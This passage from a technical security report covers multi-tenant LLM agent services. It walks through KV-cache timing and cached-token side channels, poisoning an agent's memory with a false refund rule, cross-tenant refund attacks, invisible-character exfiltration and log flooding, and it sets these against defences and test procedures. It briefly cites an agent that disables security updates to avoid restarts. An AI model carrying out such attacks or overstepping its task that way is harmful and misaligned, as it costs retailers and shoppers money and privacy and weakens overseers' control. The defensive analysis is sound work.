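| 0% | 65% | 90% |
| 61% | 53% | 56% |
| Nearly 100% | 57% | 70% |

Abu Bakar tentatively explains the partial recovery under constant load by suggesting that steady traffic delays every request about equally, while bursts delay one request but not the next. The signal's reliability was more closely related to swings in the number of simultaneous requests than to the overlap itself.

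The nine-test figures probably overstate how well the attack would work, because they are calculated as if the tests were independent. A real attacker's first test would put the guess in the cache and make the next eight uninformative. To test again, the attacker would have to wait for the entry to disappear and for the victim to resend the text.

The signal also collapsed on a vLLM system spread over two machines, where the ratio fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests with SGLang were inconclusive because another workload was using the same chips.

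Attack success rates measured on quiet test machines therefore overstate the risk of timing attacks on a busy service. But heavy traffic is poor protection, because attackers can wait until it drops at night. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) also found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap is wider for larger models and longer shared prompt prefixes, and narrower on faster chips. A supplier should test its service at the quietest hour, with its largest model and longest shared prefix.

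### What model suppliers report and promise

An attacker may be able to detect cache hits without measuring response times. Model suppliers charge less for cached tokens, so many report the number of cached tokens in each request. Other users' traffic adds noise to response times but not to this count. In an example response from OpenAI, 1,920 of 2,006 prompt tokens came from the cache.

Customers' privacy then depends on who shares a cache. OpenAI states that it does not share prompt caches between organisations, and its *Prompt Caching 101* adds that members of the same organisation can share one. Microsoft similarly states that it does not share caches between Azure subscriptions. The other rows in the table come from Pennas and colleagues' review of suppliers' documentation.

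| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one Azure subscription |
| Anthropic | Users of one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one cloud project |
| vLLM, run by the company itself | Everyone, unless the operator changes the default |

OpenAI typically clears cache entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. Azure offers an option to keep them for up to 24 hours, which gives an attacker much longer to guess their contents.

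### Gateways that merge customers

These boundaries separate only the customers that the model supplier can tell apart. Many businesses reach models through a gateway that gives each customer its own login. If the gateway forwards all their requests with one shared credential, the supplier sees them as a single customer.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) tested five open-source gateways with two customers sharing one credential. The first customer sent a long random text, the second sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated text. With OpenAI's models, the reported numbers of cached tokens were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second number is the leak, because it shows the second customer that someone else had already sent that text. The final zero shows that the system didn't report reuse for every request. All five gateways leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic,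 and none gave each customer a separate credential by default.

The team also studied 28 popular models on OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, and found leaks between accounts for 12 of them. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic in the sample. One model showed no leak on the route tested, and the other 15 were untested or gave inconclusive results. On one route, text leaked in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own credentials and in none of the five where each customer supplied its own.

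On another live route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in a row that they had planted themselves. There were only four options for each word, so this was far easier than recovering a stranger's prompt.

The retailers' supplier would have the same problem if it bought model access from OpenAI through one account, because OpenAI would treat retailers A and B as one organisation and could let them share a cache. With Anthropic, the supplier could give each retailer its own workspace, but Sun and colleagues note a limit of 100 workspaces per organisation, so a supplier with more customers would need another way to separate them.

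### Defences and their costs

The most direct fix is to include the customer in the lookup key. The server adds a secret value for each customer, called a salt, to the first block:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens in block 0).

Every later lookup key depends on the salted one, so company B's requests can no longer match company A's entries. vLLM offers this salt as an option. The program should set the salt from the session record, as it does the company label. If all of company A's shoppers share one salt, though, one shopper can still test guesses about another.

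Calculating the salt takes about a millionth of a second. The main drawback is that customers can no longer reuse each other's work, as with full partitioning, which gives each customer a separate cache. To allow some reuse, Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the shared text ends. The retailers could then share the supplier's system prompt, while company A's instructions and everything after them stayed private.

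CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, lets users share cache entries until their prompts diverge. It records who created each entry and flags the entry when a second user reuses it. Other users can still reuse a flagged entry, but not another user's cached text that follows it.

Two other systems share only text that a detector classifies as harmless. SafeKV keeps each new cache entry private until checks clear it (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*). CachePrune, from several of the researchers behind PromptPeek, removes individual sensitive tokens and shares the stretches of text between them, wherever those stretches appear in a prompt (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CACHEPRUNE*). It recomputes a quarter of the tokens in each reused stretch because their keys and values depended on the earlier context.

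| Defence | Effect on speed | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | First token 2–9% later on a 13-billion-parameter model and 8–39% later on a 70-billion one | Nothing between users through the cache |
| Salt added after the shared text | Keeps an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing, with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones | Anything secret in the shared text |
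| CacheSolidarity | Up to 30% lower delay than with separate caches | Private text in the first block; a correct first guess |
| SafeKV | Up to 41% less added delay than with separate caches | Sensitive text that the detector misses |
| CachePrune | First token 2.4 to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing | Sensitive text that the detector misses; clues in the surrounding words |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the teams used different models, prompts and baselines. The 93% is a projection from Addagada's timings, and nobody has yet measured it on a working system.

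CacheSolidarity's gaps look small in ordinary chats. In four public datasets, at most 1.35% of prompts had private details in the first block, and an attacker's first guess would have succeeded for about 3% on average. But the returns form puts the phone number in the first block, which CacheSolidarity doesn't protect. CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when heavy traffic hides the timing signal. An operator should disable this automatic shutoff if customers can see cached-token counts, because traffic doesn't hide those.

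Detectors miss different kinds of private information. Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV, which protected about 97% of prompts with private details, slightly more than CacheSolidarity did. Their version missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". In CachePrune's tests, attackers could not directly recover any token the detector had marked, but they could guess 2.2% of the marked tokens exactly from the surrounding words. A detector built to find names and phone numbers would probably also overlook company A's confidential refund limit.

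CachePrune's speed gains are likely to be smaller in practice, because the main tests sent each prompt soon after a near-copy of it. Answer quality also fell slightly on two of the three datasets.

Random delays are a weak alternative. Chu and colleagues point out that a server would have to slow cached replies almost to the speed of the slowest uncached ones, which would remove most of the benefit of caching. Delays would also leave the reported token counts unchanged.

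For the retailers' supplier, adding a salt after the shared system prompt is probably the best choice, because it doesn't depend on a detector and keeps the largest piece of common text reusable. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests and estimated that a similar split for gateways raised the bill by only 1.7% to 2.5%. The separation has to hold in every request that reaches the model, including retries and requests sent through a second gateway. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a second gateway replaced the customer's identity with its own, and the leak returned.

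## What the lists leave out

A supplier could work through both OWASP lists and still let its two retailers share a KV cache. The 2026 LLM list's entry on sensitive information disclosure does count timing and cache-hit behaviour among the ways confidential data can get out, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools. OWASP advises treating each of these as an output, with the same classification and redaction rules as the answer itself. But redaction only removes content, such as a phone number, so it can't hide that an answer arrived a tenth of a second early.

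### Three kinds of gap

The cache leak is an example of a *missing control*. An entry describes the threat, but the recommended controls would barely reduce the attack's likelihood or harm, even if they worked as intended. A threat has a *missing entry* if no entry describes it. With *split ownership*, several entries each cover part of an attack, and no team is responsible for the whole.

Gaps caused by split ownership are the hardest to notice. In the case of the false refund rule that a shopper planted in company A's memory, the email team looks for injected commands and finds none, because the email only states a falsehood. The memory team confirms that the note has the right company label, and the payments team confirms that the refund is below A's limit. Each team can report that it has dealt with its own entry, but the retailer still loses money. At a small supplier where one engineer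 looks after everything, the same list might leave no such gap.

For this test, an entry should count only if it describes the route the attack takes, since almost any leak could otherwise fall under "disclosure of sensitive information". A control should count even if it is imperfect. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection has no clean equivalent of the parameterised query, but layered defences still make injections rarer and less harmful, so prompt injection doesn't count as lacking a control.

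### MAESTRO's twelve blind spots

A playbook for MAESTRO, the threat-modelling method that OWASP points to for agents, includes one attempt to list OWASP's omissions. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents. Its *Threat Taxonomy* describes twelve "blindspot vectors", numbered BV-1 to BV-12. The playbook compared them with T1 to T15, the first version of OWASP's longer catalogue, which predates both current Top 10s. Most of the twelve now have an entry.

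| Blind spot | Closest current entry | Still a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| BV-1 Flooding the context window to push out the developer's instructions | ASI06 | No |
| BV-2 Tool descriptions that change after approval | ASI04, with T16 and T17 in the longer catalogue | No |
| BV-3 Malicious software packages with familiar names | LLM04, ASI04 | No |
| BV-4 Tool results that make a model reveal its system prompt | LLM08 | No |
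| BV-5 Failed isolation between tenants | LLM09, ASI06 | Yes, split ownership |
| BV-6 Running up the victim's bill | LLM06 | No |
| BV-7 False memories planted through messages between agents | ASI06 | No |
| BV-8 Data hidden in invisible characters | LLM02 | Yes, missing control |
| BV-9 Permissions that change between check and use | LLM03, ASI03 | No |
| BV-10 Tampering with a model's intermediate reasoning | LLM01 | No |
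| BV-11 Access tokens relayed along a chain of agents | ASI03 | No |
| BV-12 Flooding the logs to hide an attack | T8 in the longer catalogue | Yes, missing entry |

Several of the nine closed gaps have quite specific coverage. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* lists context window saturation as one of the three main routes for memory and context poisoning. Invicti reports that the 2026 list recommends countering cost attacks with spending caps, token-based limits, and circuit breakers for agents. Respan describes a policy engine that handles changing permissions by rechecking the purpose and details of a privileged action when the agent carries it out. The Nexus Guard's *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk* cites an OWASP example in which a privileged agent shares its full credentials with a less privileged one.

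Some of the twelve blind spots were only partial. MAESTRO's own summary of T1 to T15 lists supply-chain problems as a sign of T13, API quotas as a sign of T4 and token replay as a sign of T9. These overlap with BV-3, BV-6 and BV-11.

The lists do omit log flooding, in which an attacker generates huge numbers of legitimate-looking log entries so that investigators never find the important ones. T8 covers the opposite problem, logs that lack detail, and OWASP recommends comprehensive, signed logs. Signatures would not help against flooding, since every entry in the flood is genuine, and logging more events could make the important entries even harder to find.

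A narrower problem is that an agent can encode a shopper's address in Unicode characters that people can't see but a program can read. The entry on sensitive information disclosure covers confidential data in a model's answer, but a redaction filter that looks for addresses would miss an encoded one. Removing invisible characters would stop the simplest version of this, but data encoded in an answer's formatting would be harder to catch.

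The playbook calls its BV numbers and its own additions, T16 to T47, "project-local identifiers" and warns that they may diverge from OWASP's future releases. OWASP's catalogue now has its own T16 and T17, so a security report that cites "T16" should also name the source.

### Seven candidates

Shared memory, shared servers and long agent chains raise some problems more specific than MAESTRO's twelve. The table applies the same test to seven of them. Judgements that depend on a control being absent are less certain, because a single recommendation inside an entry could overturn them.

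| Candidate | Closest entry | Kind of gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer influences another's agent | ASI06, LLM09 | Split ownership | Medium |
| Side channels in shared caches | LLM02 | Missing control | Medium |
| Deletion of notes derived from a deleted memory | ASI06 | Missing control, short of restoring the whole memory | Medium |
| Sources lost when an agent summarises | ASI06 | Missing control, in part | Medium |
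| Authority that outlives its task | ASI03, LLM03 | No clear gap | Medium |
| Actions that nobody can trace through a chain | T8 in the longer catalogue | Missing entry in both Top 10s | High |
| Attacks that combine several entries | Several | Split ownership | High |

**Influence between customers.** Both lists cover tenants to some extent. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* places cross-tenant leaks in vector search under memory and context poisoning, and recommends separating memory by user and tenant. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes memory reuse across tenants among the features that distinguish agents from older software. Respan mentions cross-tenant retrieval under LLM09.

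This covers memory and search, but company B could also influence A's agent in other ways. If B's code replaces a program that A's agent runs, the closest entry is ASI05, on unexpected code execution. If B's training data changes the answers that A's shoppers get, the closest is LLM05, on data and model poisoning. If B changes A's refund limit, that might be an ordinary access-control failure that belongs on OWASP's list for web applications. The supplier's teams for memory, search, code and models could each deal with their own entry while nobody tests whether B can change what A's agent does.

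The obvious fix for cache side channels is to include the tenant in the cache's lookup key, as the retailers' supplier could do with a salt. NVIDIA has warned developers about such leaks. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, a post on a personal blog, reports that most software stacks do not use tenant-specific keys by default. In the author's test on a local machine, the times for cached and uncached prompts differed by a factor of 17.8, and the correct guess ranked first within tens of requests.

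There is a fairly strong case that the list is missing a control, because classifying and redacting text would not change these timings. Confidence is only medium because a reader could take the list's general advice on separating tenants to include caches, though they would first have to know that the model server has a cache.

**Derived memories.** Developer Will Velida checked a personal health-tracking agent called Biotrackr against OWASP's nine guidelines for ASI06. The guidelines he quotes in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* include keeping sensitive data for as short a time as possible and recording the source of each memory. PointGuard AI adds that unverified entries should lose weight over time. OWASP's longer catalogue recommends snapshots that a company can restore after an attack.

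If a shopper asks company A to delete their personal data, restoring a snapshot would also discard genuine notes written since, which is hard to justify when there has been no attack. The supplier instead has to find each summary that used the shopper's emails, and none of these recommendations involves tracing summaries to their sources.

One ASI06 guideline comes close to solving the problem of lost sources. It advises against automatically putting an agent's own output, which includes its summaries, back into trusted memory. If developers applied it strictly, every summary would need a check before entering trusted memory. That would be safe, but many agents depend on saving summaries automatically.

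Biotrackr shows how a developer can follow the guidelines and still lose the source of an answer. The program saves the agent's answers and the names of the tools it used, but discards the tools' raw results. Velida counts this as a protection because it keeps hostile text in a tool result out of permanent storage. But hostile text could still influence the answer before the program discards it. The program would then save the answer as the assistant's, without the text that influenced it. Velida acknowledges part of this risk, noting that an old answer re-enters the context when the user continues a conversation.

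The guidelines would need one more rule, that a summary inherits the trust level of its least trusted source. Recording the time and the tool's name is useful, but it doesn't carry that trust level over to the summary.

Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* includes short-lived, narrow credentials among the measures for ASI03. These credentials and the recheck at execution that Respan describes would together stop most uses of an approval or token that has outlived its task. Some suppliers will apply these measures badly, but that isn't a gap in the lists.

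OWASP recognised the problem of untraceable actions in T8 but gave it no separate entry in either Top 10, and many readers will see only those shorter lists.

**Combined attacks.** In one example from OWASP's catalogue, an agent fetches sensitive data with one tool and then includes it in an answer the user can see. Each step may be within the agent's permissions. Akto recommends monitoring for sequences of tool calls that are harmful only in combination, which would help within a single agent. The false refund rule is harder to detect this way because it passes through an email system, a memory store and a payment tool, and the attack may take weeks from first step to last.

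OWASP recognizes that risks can combine. According to Invicti, OWASP's entry on hidden context explains that exposure can amplify other risks, since a leaked tool description can show an attacker what to misuse. But teams tend to assign and close numbered entries one at a time.

### Should the lists be complete?

A Top 10 is an awareness document, and a longer one might be less useful. Respan reports that OWASP decided against new categories in 2026 because it thought categories with little content would fragment the list for no gain. MAESTRO's playbook, by contrast, covers 57 threats. Its numbering runs to T47, with two numbers reserved, and the twelve blind spots make up the rest. That suits a security team reviewing a design layer by layer, but most developers would probably not read it. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours.

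A short list can also help readers find problems it doesn't describe. While checking Biotrackr, Velida found that the program saved messages without scanning them, kept conversations indefinitely, and had no alerts for unusual activity. All sessions also shared one cache of tool results, keyed only by data type and date. This did no harm in an app with one user, but in a shared product it could have given one person's health data to another. The guideline only recommends isolating users' sessions, but Velida knew the program well enough to apply that advice to a cache the guideline doesn't mention.

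Other guidance covers most ordinary isolation. OWASP's agent catalogue deliberately leaves general threats to documents such as its API Security Top 10. OWASP's current list for web applications ranks broken access control first, a category that would cover the missing ownership checks in Dify. Its Application Security Verification Standard has about 350 testable requirements. Amazon Web Services advises customers to partition agents' memory by session, user or tenant, and to let each agent reach only its own partition. An entry on tenant isolation in the LLM list would repeat much of this.

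OWASP does address separation between customers. Its 2026 vector entry covers inference between them as well as ordinary access control.

These are good reasons not to expect a complete Top 10, and they largely answer the criticism about stored data. They answer it less well for model caches and for notes derived from other notes. A standard written for web applications has little reason to cover either, and AWS's advice to partition memory doesn't help a company find a false claim that has spread within its own partition.

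Respan points out that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, even though OWASP presents them as guidance. A supplier that has "covered the OWASP Top 10" may have followed all the advice on redaction and still run one cache for all its customers.

OWASP could fix much of this without adding a category. The entry on sensitive information disclosure could recommend separate cache keys for each tenant. ASI06 could include rules for what a summary inherits from its sources and what happens to the summary when someone deletes a source. The case for a new entry is stronger for untraceable actions, because a company that can't reconstruct what its agents did will struggle to investigate any of the other risks.

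### Could incident databases record these failures?

OWASP's incident data can't show how much these gaps matter. An incident usually reaches a public database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and publishes an account. Slow failures and failures between customers can drop out at any of these steps.

An attacker who probes a cache sends ordinary requests and gets ordinary answers, without breaking anything or moving the victim's data. A note containing a false refund rule may cost company A £40 at a time for months, and the refunds could look like generous customer service. If the logs don't link the refunds to the note, staff may blame a careless employee or a model error.

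Poor logs can also keep a recorded incident out of the statistics. OWASP could not classify about 14% of its incidents because the records lacked detail. These were not necessarily failures in agent chains, but an untraceable failure would be more likely than most to go unclassified, so the incident data probably understates untraceable actions.

When a failure crosses from one customer to another, neither can see all of it. Company A may notice strange refunds but can't see Company B's activity. The supplier can see both sides, but publishing the incident could drive customers away, and customers of a hosted service have nothing to patch anyway.

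Security researchers looked for and disclosed some of these flaws, including the ones in Dify, Writer and ChatGPT. Some slow attacks on memory have become public the same way. OWASP (2025) illustrates ASI06 with an attack that a researcher demonstrated on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco's researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code and that could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent injection.

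A database can record that a flaw existed, but often not whether anyone exploited it. In the Dialogflow case, Google's logs would not have shown that an attacker had replaced the shared file. A low incident count is therefore very weak evidence that these threats are rare. Practitioners' votes can make up for some of the missing data, but only for threats the voters already know about.

Suppliers could collect better evidence themselves by planting a unique, harmless phrase in each test tenant's documents and memories, then counting how often it appears in another tenant's sessions. This would catch leaks through search and memory but miss a cache side channel, because the attacker learns from response times without the phrase ever appearing in their session.

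## Extending a threat model to cover agents

The false refund rule can get past three teams if each checks only its own entry on a list. A threat model instead starts from the system and records what it must protect, from whom, where an attacker could get in, and which controls apply. Security teams wrote threat models long before agents existed, and they can still use the older methods to find many of the problems in the retailers' service.

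### STRIDE and data-flow diagrams

The team usually starts by drawing a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, processes are programs that do work, data stores hold information, and data flows are the arrows between them. In the retailers' service, a shopper is an external entity, the support agent is a process, the memory is a data store, and the shopper's email is a data flow. The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parties that the team trusts differently.

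STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, gives the team six kinds of threat to look for.

| Threat | Example in the retailers' service |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in to the console as one of company A's staff |
| Tampering | An intruder edits a note in the memory database |
| Repudiation | An employee denies approving a refund, and nobody can prove otherwise |
| Information disclosure | A search for company A returns company B's notes |
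| Denial of service | A flood of emails stops the agent from answering anyone |
| Elevation of privilege | A shopper gains a staff member's permissions |

STRIDE also specifies which threats to consider for each kind of element, such as information disclosure for data stores. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to missing threats. But STRIDE remains the usual baseline because it is easy to learn and adapt.

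### When data can change what a process does

A flow into an agent can deliver bad data, as it can in an ordinary program, but it can also give the agent a new task. The support agent has six incoming flows (instructions, emails, document passages, memories, order records and refund confirmations) and five tools. Any flow can influence how the agent uses any tool, so the team has 30 combinations to consider, though the diagram shows only 11 arrows.

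STRIDE also works best when an attacker breaks a rule. The shopper who planted the false refund rule wrote from their own address, so there was no spoofing. Nobody altered the email or broke into the memory database. The agent wrote the note itself, as it was allowed to. The shopper never gained a staff account. An experienced analyst could file the attack under tampering or elevation of privilege, but probably only if they already knew about it.

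Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks it needs extra categories for AI. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to agents.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's own method, MAESTRO, lists threats for each of its seven layers. The table shows where the retailers' service fits in these layers and gives one of Huang's threats for each.

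| Layer | In the retailers' service | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model behind both agents | A hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | The document index and the memory store | Hostile content in the retrieval process |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that runs the agent loop | Malicious code in a software library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Model servers and containers | An intruder who moves from one machine to others |
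| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring | Private data exposed in the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Injection filters and other security tools, across all layers | An attacker who evades an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agents' dealings with shoppers, staff and each other | An agent manipulated into misusing its tools |

The team goes through the layers one at a time and then looks for attacks that cross them. In Huang's example, an intruder breaks into a container (layer 4) and plants data in the agent's store (layer 2), which corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1). The false refund rule also crosses layers, so a team that didn't look for cross-layer attacks could easily split responsibility for it between several owners again.

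MAESTRO is useful for reminding a team of parts of the system it might forget, such as the logs. It is less helpful for working out whose data each part holds. Huang's original lists include no threats between tenants, though the playbook includes one among its blind spots.

The layer numbers may soon change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review on 22 June, has ten layers in three groups and puts more emphasis on governance, safety, monitoring and identity. A team should therefore record which version it used.

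### Trials of the methods

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat-modelling methods for generative AI at a small company whose system reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's 2025 LLM list. Nine of the list's ten entries applied to the system. The STRIDE-based method covered three of those nine, and the other two methods covered four.

The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, which is a serious failure for a system that reads email attachments from outside senders. None of the three methods identified excessive agency, supply-chain weaknesses, improper output handling, leaked system prompts or misinformation. The comparison covers only one system, so it can't show how the methods usually perform.

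That trial did not include MAESTRO. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to do a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five system designs.

STRIDE-GPT found 19 of the catalogue's 48 threats in full and 13 in part, and it found no threats that the catalogue lacked. After settling one disagreement, two outside reviewers judged that the other 16 were valid threats and that the tool's results did not cover them. The tool missed only one of nine threats involving misused authority, but four of seven involving accountability, such as a lack of evidence for resolving a dispute.

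This is weak evidence that MAESTRO is the better method. The researchers had built the MAESTRO catalogue themselves, but they applied STRIDE through a single automated run per design, and a team of people using STRIDE might have found more. No published trial seems to have had separate teams apply the two methods to the same system. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent, which shows that the method is usable but not that it is better than STRIDE.

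### Four labels for every data flow

STRIDE and MAESTRO depend on lists of known threats. A team can also label what each data flow carries and look for places where a label changes, which may reveal an attack that no list describes. Four labels cover the problems most specific to agents that keep memory and serve several customers.

- **Authority:** whose permissions the flow uses.
- **Tenant:** which customer the content and its effects belong to.
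- **Trust:** the least trusted person who could have influenced the content.
- **Lifetime:** how long the content or permission stays usable.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw the data-flow diagram, including flows that people tend to forget, such as memory writes, caches, logs and background summaries.
2. Label every flow. A model's output gets the lowest trust level of anything in its context.
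3. Compare each flow with the flows that feed it and with how the receiver uses it. Mark the flow if it raises trust, widens authority, crosses tenants or outlives its purpose.
4. Give each marked flow a control, preferably one that an ordinary program enforces, and a test that the control could fail.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a tool, a model, a memory store or a new kind of customer.

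A flow raises trust if the receiver relies on the content more than its least trusted source deserves. It widens authority if it lets someone read or do something that the intersection rule forbids. It crosses tenants if one company's content, credentials or instructions affect another company. It outlives its purpose if something it carried remains usable after the task it was meant for.

The labels combine ideas behind defences that researchers have tested separately, but no one has tested the procedure as a whole. A team should use it alongside STRIDE and MAESTRO, because it misses attacks that don't change any label. For example, a flood of emails can stop the service while leaving every label the same.

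### What to protect, and from whom

The supplier has to protect the money in both companies' accounts, shoppers' personal details, each company's documents and rules, and the credentials for connected systems. Agent memory and logs are also assets, because an attacker can profit by changing them even if a copy of either would be useless.

| Adversary | Starting access | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|
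| Outside emailer | Can put text in front of the support agent | A refund without evidence, or another shopper's address |
| Malicious customer, such as an employee of company A | Can log in to the console, edit A's instructions and upload documents | Company B's documents or money |
| Compromised tool supplier | Can change a tool's code, description or results | Any data or account the tool can reach |
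| No attacker, but an agent that acts wrongly | Has all the agent's normal permissions | None |

Aviv and colleagues assume that an attacker gains all the permissions of every component they take over. Under that assumption, compromising the payment tool would do the most damage, because it holds credentials for both retailers.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies co-wrote, describes a compromised tool in a similar service. An agent that sorts customers' support tickets relies on a scheduling tool from another company, and an attacker takes over that tool. The agent keeps using permission decisions it saved at start-up, which lets the attacker reach sensitive account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

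The guidance also gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, a support agent judged on how quickly it closes cases might grant refunds that it should question.

### The retailers' service, flow by flow

The table labels the main flows for a session that belongs to company A. "Outsider" means a shopper or another stranger could have influenced the content.

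| Flow | Authority | Tenant | Lowest trust | Lifetime | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the support agent | Supplier and company A | A, plus a prompt shared with B | A's staff | Until someone edits them | Nothing, if they affect only A's sessions |
| Shopper's email to the support agent | Shopper | A | Outsider | This case | Widens authority, since the agent can do more than the shopper |
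| Document passages to the support agent | A's staff | A, if the filter works | A's staff | Until someone replaces them | May cross tenants |
| Memories to the support agent | Support agent | A | Outsider | Until someone deletes them | Raises trust; outlives its purpose |
| Tickets and order records to either agent | The agent that asks | A | Outsider, because they include shoppers' comments | This session | Raises trust; may widen authority |
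| Support agent to memory | Support agent | A | Outsider | Until someone deletes the note | Raises trust; outlives its purpose |
| Support agent to refund agent | Refund agent | Whichever company the message names | Outsider | This refund | Raises trust; widens authority; may cross tenants |
| Refund agent to staff for approval | Staff member | A | Outsider | Until payment | Raises trust |
| Refund agent to payment tool | Both companies' credentials | Whichever company the message names | Outsider | Permanent once paid | Widens authority; may cross tenants |
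| Refund agent's confirmation to the support agent | Refund agent | A | Outsider | This session | May widen authority |
| Support agent's reply to the shopper | Support agent | A | Outsider | Permanent | May widen authority by revealing private data |
| Either agent to the model servers' cache | Supplier | A and B | Outsider | Minutes or hours | Crosses tenants; outlives its purpose |
| Either agent to the logs | Supplier | A and B | Outsider | Months | May cross tenants or raise trust if an agent reads them |

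Twelve of the 13 flows need a control. That is a lot, but one control often covers several flows.

| Change | Controls |
|---|---|
| Raises trust | Store a shopper's statement as a claim about one case; show staff the original email; check refund rules against A's current policy |
| Widens authority | Limit each session's credentials to one shopper's case; check replies for other shoppers' details |
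| Crosses tenants | Take the company from the session record in every search, tool call and cache lookup; load only that company's credentials |
| Outlives its purpose | Set expiry dates on memories, cache entries, approvals and log data |

The hand-over to the refund agent can change three labels at once, so the supplier should check it most strictly. A program could fill in the company, order number and amount from verified records, so that the model writes only the reason. The refund agent would have to treat that reason as an unverified claim.

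### From an email to a refund

The shopper's false rule begins as an outsider's statement about one late parcel. When the agent saves it as a note, the statement keeps its low trust level, but in later sessions the agent reads it as company A's rule. Saving it also extends its lifetime from that one case to as long as the note remains in memory.

When the support agent later applies the note to the broken mug, it tells the refund agent that no photo is needed. The statement now seems to come from another agent and can trigger a payment that the first shopper could not have triggered directly.

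The supplier could break this chain at several points, but a check just before payment would also catch a false rule that the agent invented or misread. The program around the refund agent should look up company A's current policy and confirm that the shopper attached a photo. A person or a separate tool still has to judge whether the photo shows a broken mug.

### From company A to company B

An employee of company A buys a lamp from company B and wants a refund while keeping the lamp, which is undamaged. The employee can edit company A's instructions to the support agent, so they add a rule that certain refunds belong to company B and need no evidence. They then email company A's address with the company B order number.

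The support agent follows the instructions and names company B in the hand-over message. This changes the tenant label from A to B, although the session belongs to A. The refund agent then finds a real order in B's system, and the payment tool uses B's credentials. Company B pays for a refund that its own rules would have prohibited.

Aviv and colleagues implemented a related attack on their own test system. A small merchant collected transaction references during its normal sales and sent them to a shared service that issues payment credentials. The service looked up each reference without checking which merchant it belonged to, and released a token belonging to a rival store's customer. The log recorded only that the platform had issued a credential.

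Their fix stores the tenant with every entry and refuses any lookup from a different tenant. It also creates tokens with a separate key for each tenant and records the tenant in the log. The retailers' supplier needs all of this too, because its logs are the only way to prove to company B what happened.

The table gives a control, a signal, a recovery step and a test for each attack.

| | Email to refund | Company A to company B |
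|---|---|---|
| Preventive control | A program checks A's current policy and the attachment before each refund | The payment tool takes the company from the session and loads only that company's credential |
| Detection signal | A refund breaks the written policy in a session that retrieved a note based on an email | A session for one company touches an order, document or account of another |
| Recovery step | Block the note and everything derived from it, then review every refund that relied on it | Suspend refunds, replace the credentials, repay B and search past payments for the same mismatch |
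| Pass-or-fail test | Plant a false rule, then ask for a refund without a photo from another test account. Any payment is a fail | From a session for one test company, request a refund on the other's order. Any payment is a fail |

### Tests with marker records

Marker records are harmless planted facts that reveal a leak if they appear in the wrong company's session. The supplier can create two test companies on its live service and put markers in each company's documents, memories, orders, tickets and logs.

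A memory system may discard a random code, so a marker should look like a useful fact, such as a 37-day return period for an invented brand of lamp. The fact should also be the best answer to the tester's question, so that an unfiltered search would rank it first.

1. Ask the question from the company that owns the marker. If the marker doesn't appear, the search can't find it and the test proves nothing.
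2. Ask the same question from the other company. Check all the text that enters the model's context as well as the final answer, because a model may receive a forbidden passage without quoting it.
3. Repeat the test in a private copy of the service with the tenant filter turned off. The marker should now appear. If it doesn't, the test is too weak to detect a broken filter.
4. Change one company's instructions and upload new documents, then ask the other company's agent a fixed set of questions. Any change in its decisions needs an explanation.

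The last step tests for influence, which markers alone can miss. Cache leaks need a separate test, in which both companies send the same long, unusual text. The second company's request should show no cached tokens.

The test fails if another company's marker appears even once, because an ordinary program should block it every time. Tests that depend on a model's judgement need many trials. If a false rule causes no bad refunds in 100 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trials should use differently worded emails, because one wording may never work for reasons that don't apply to others.

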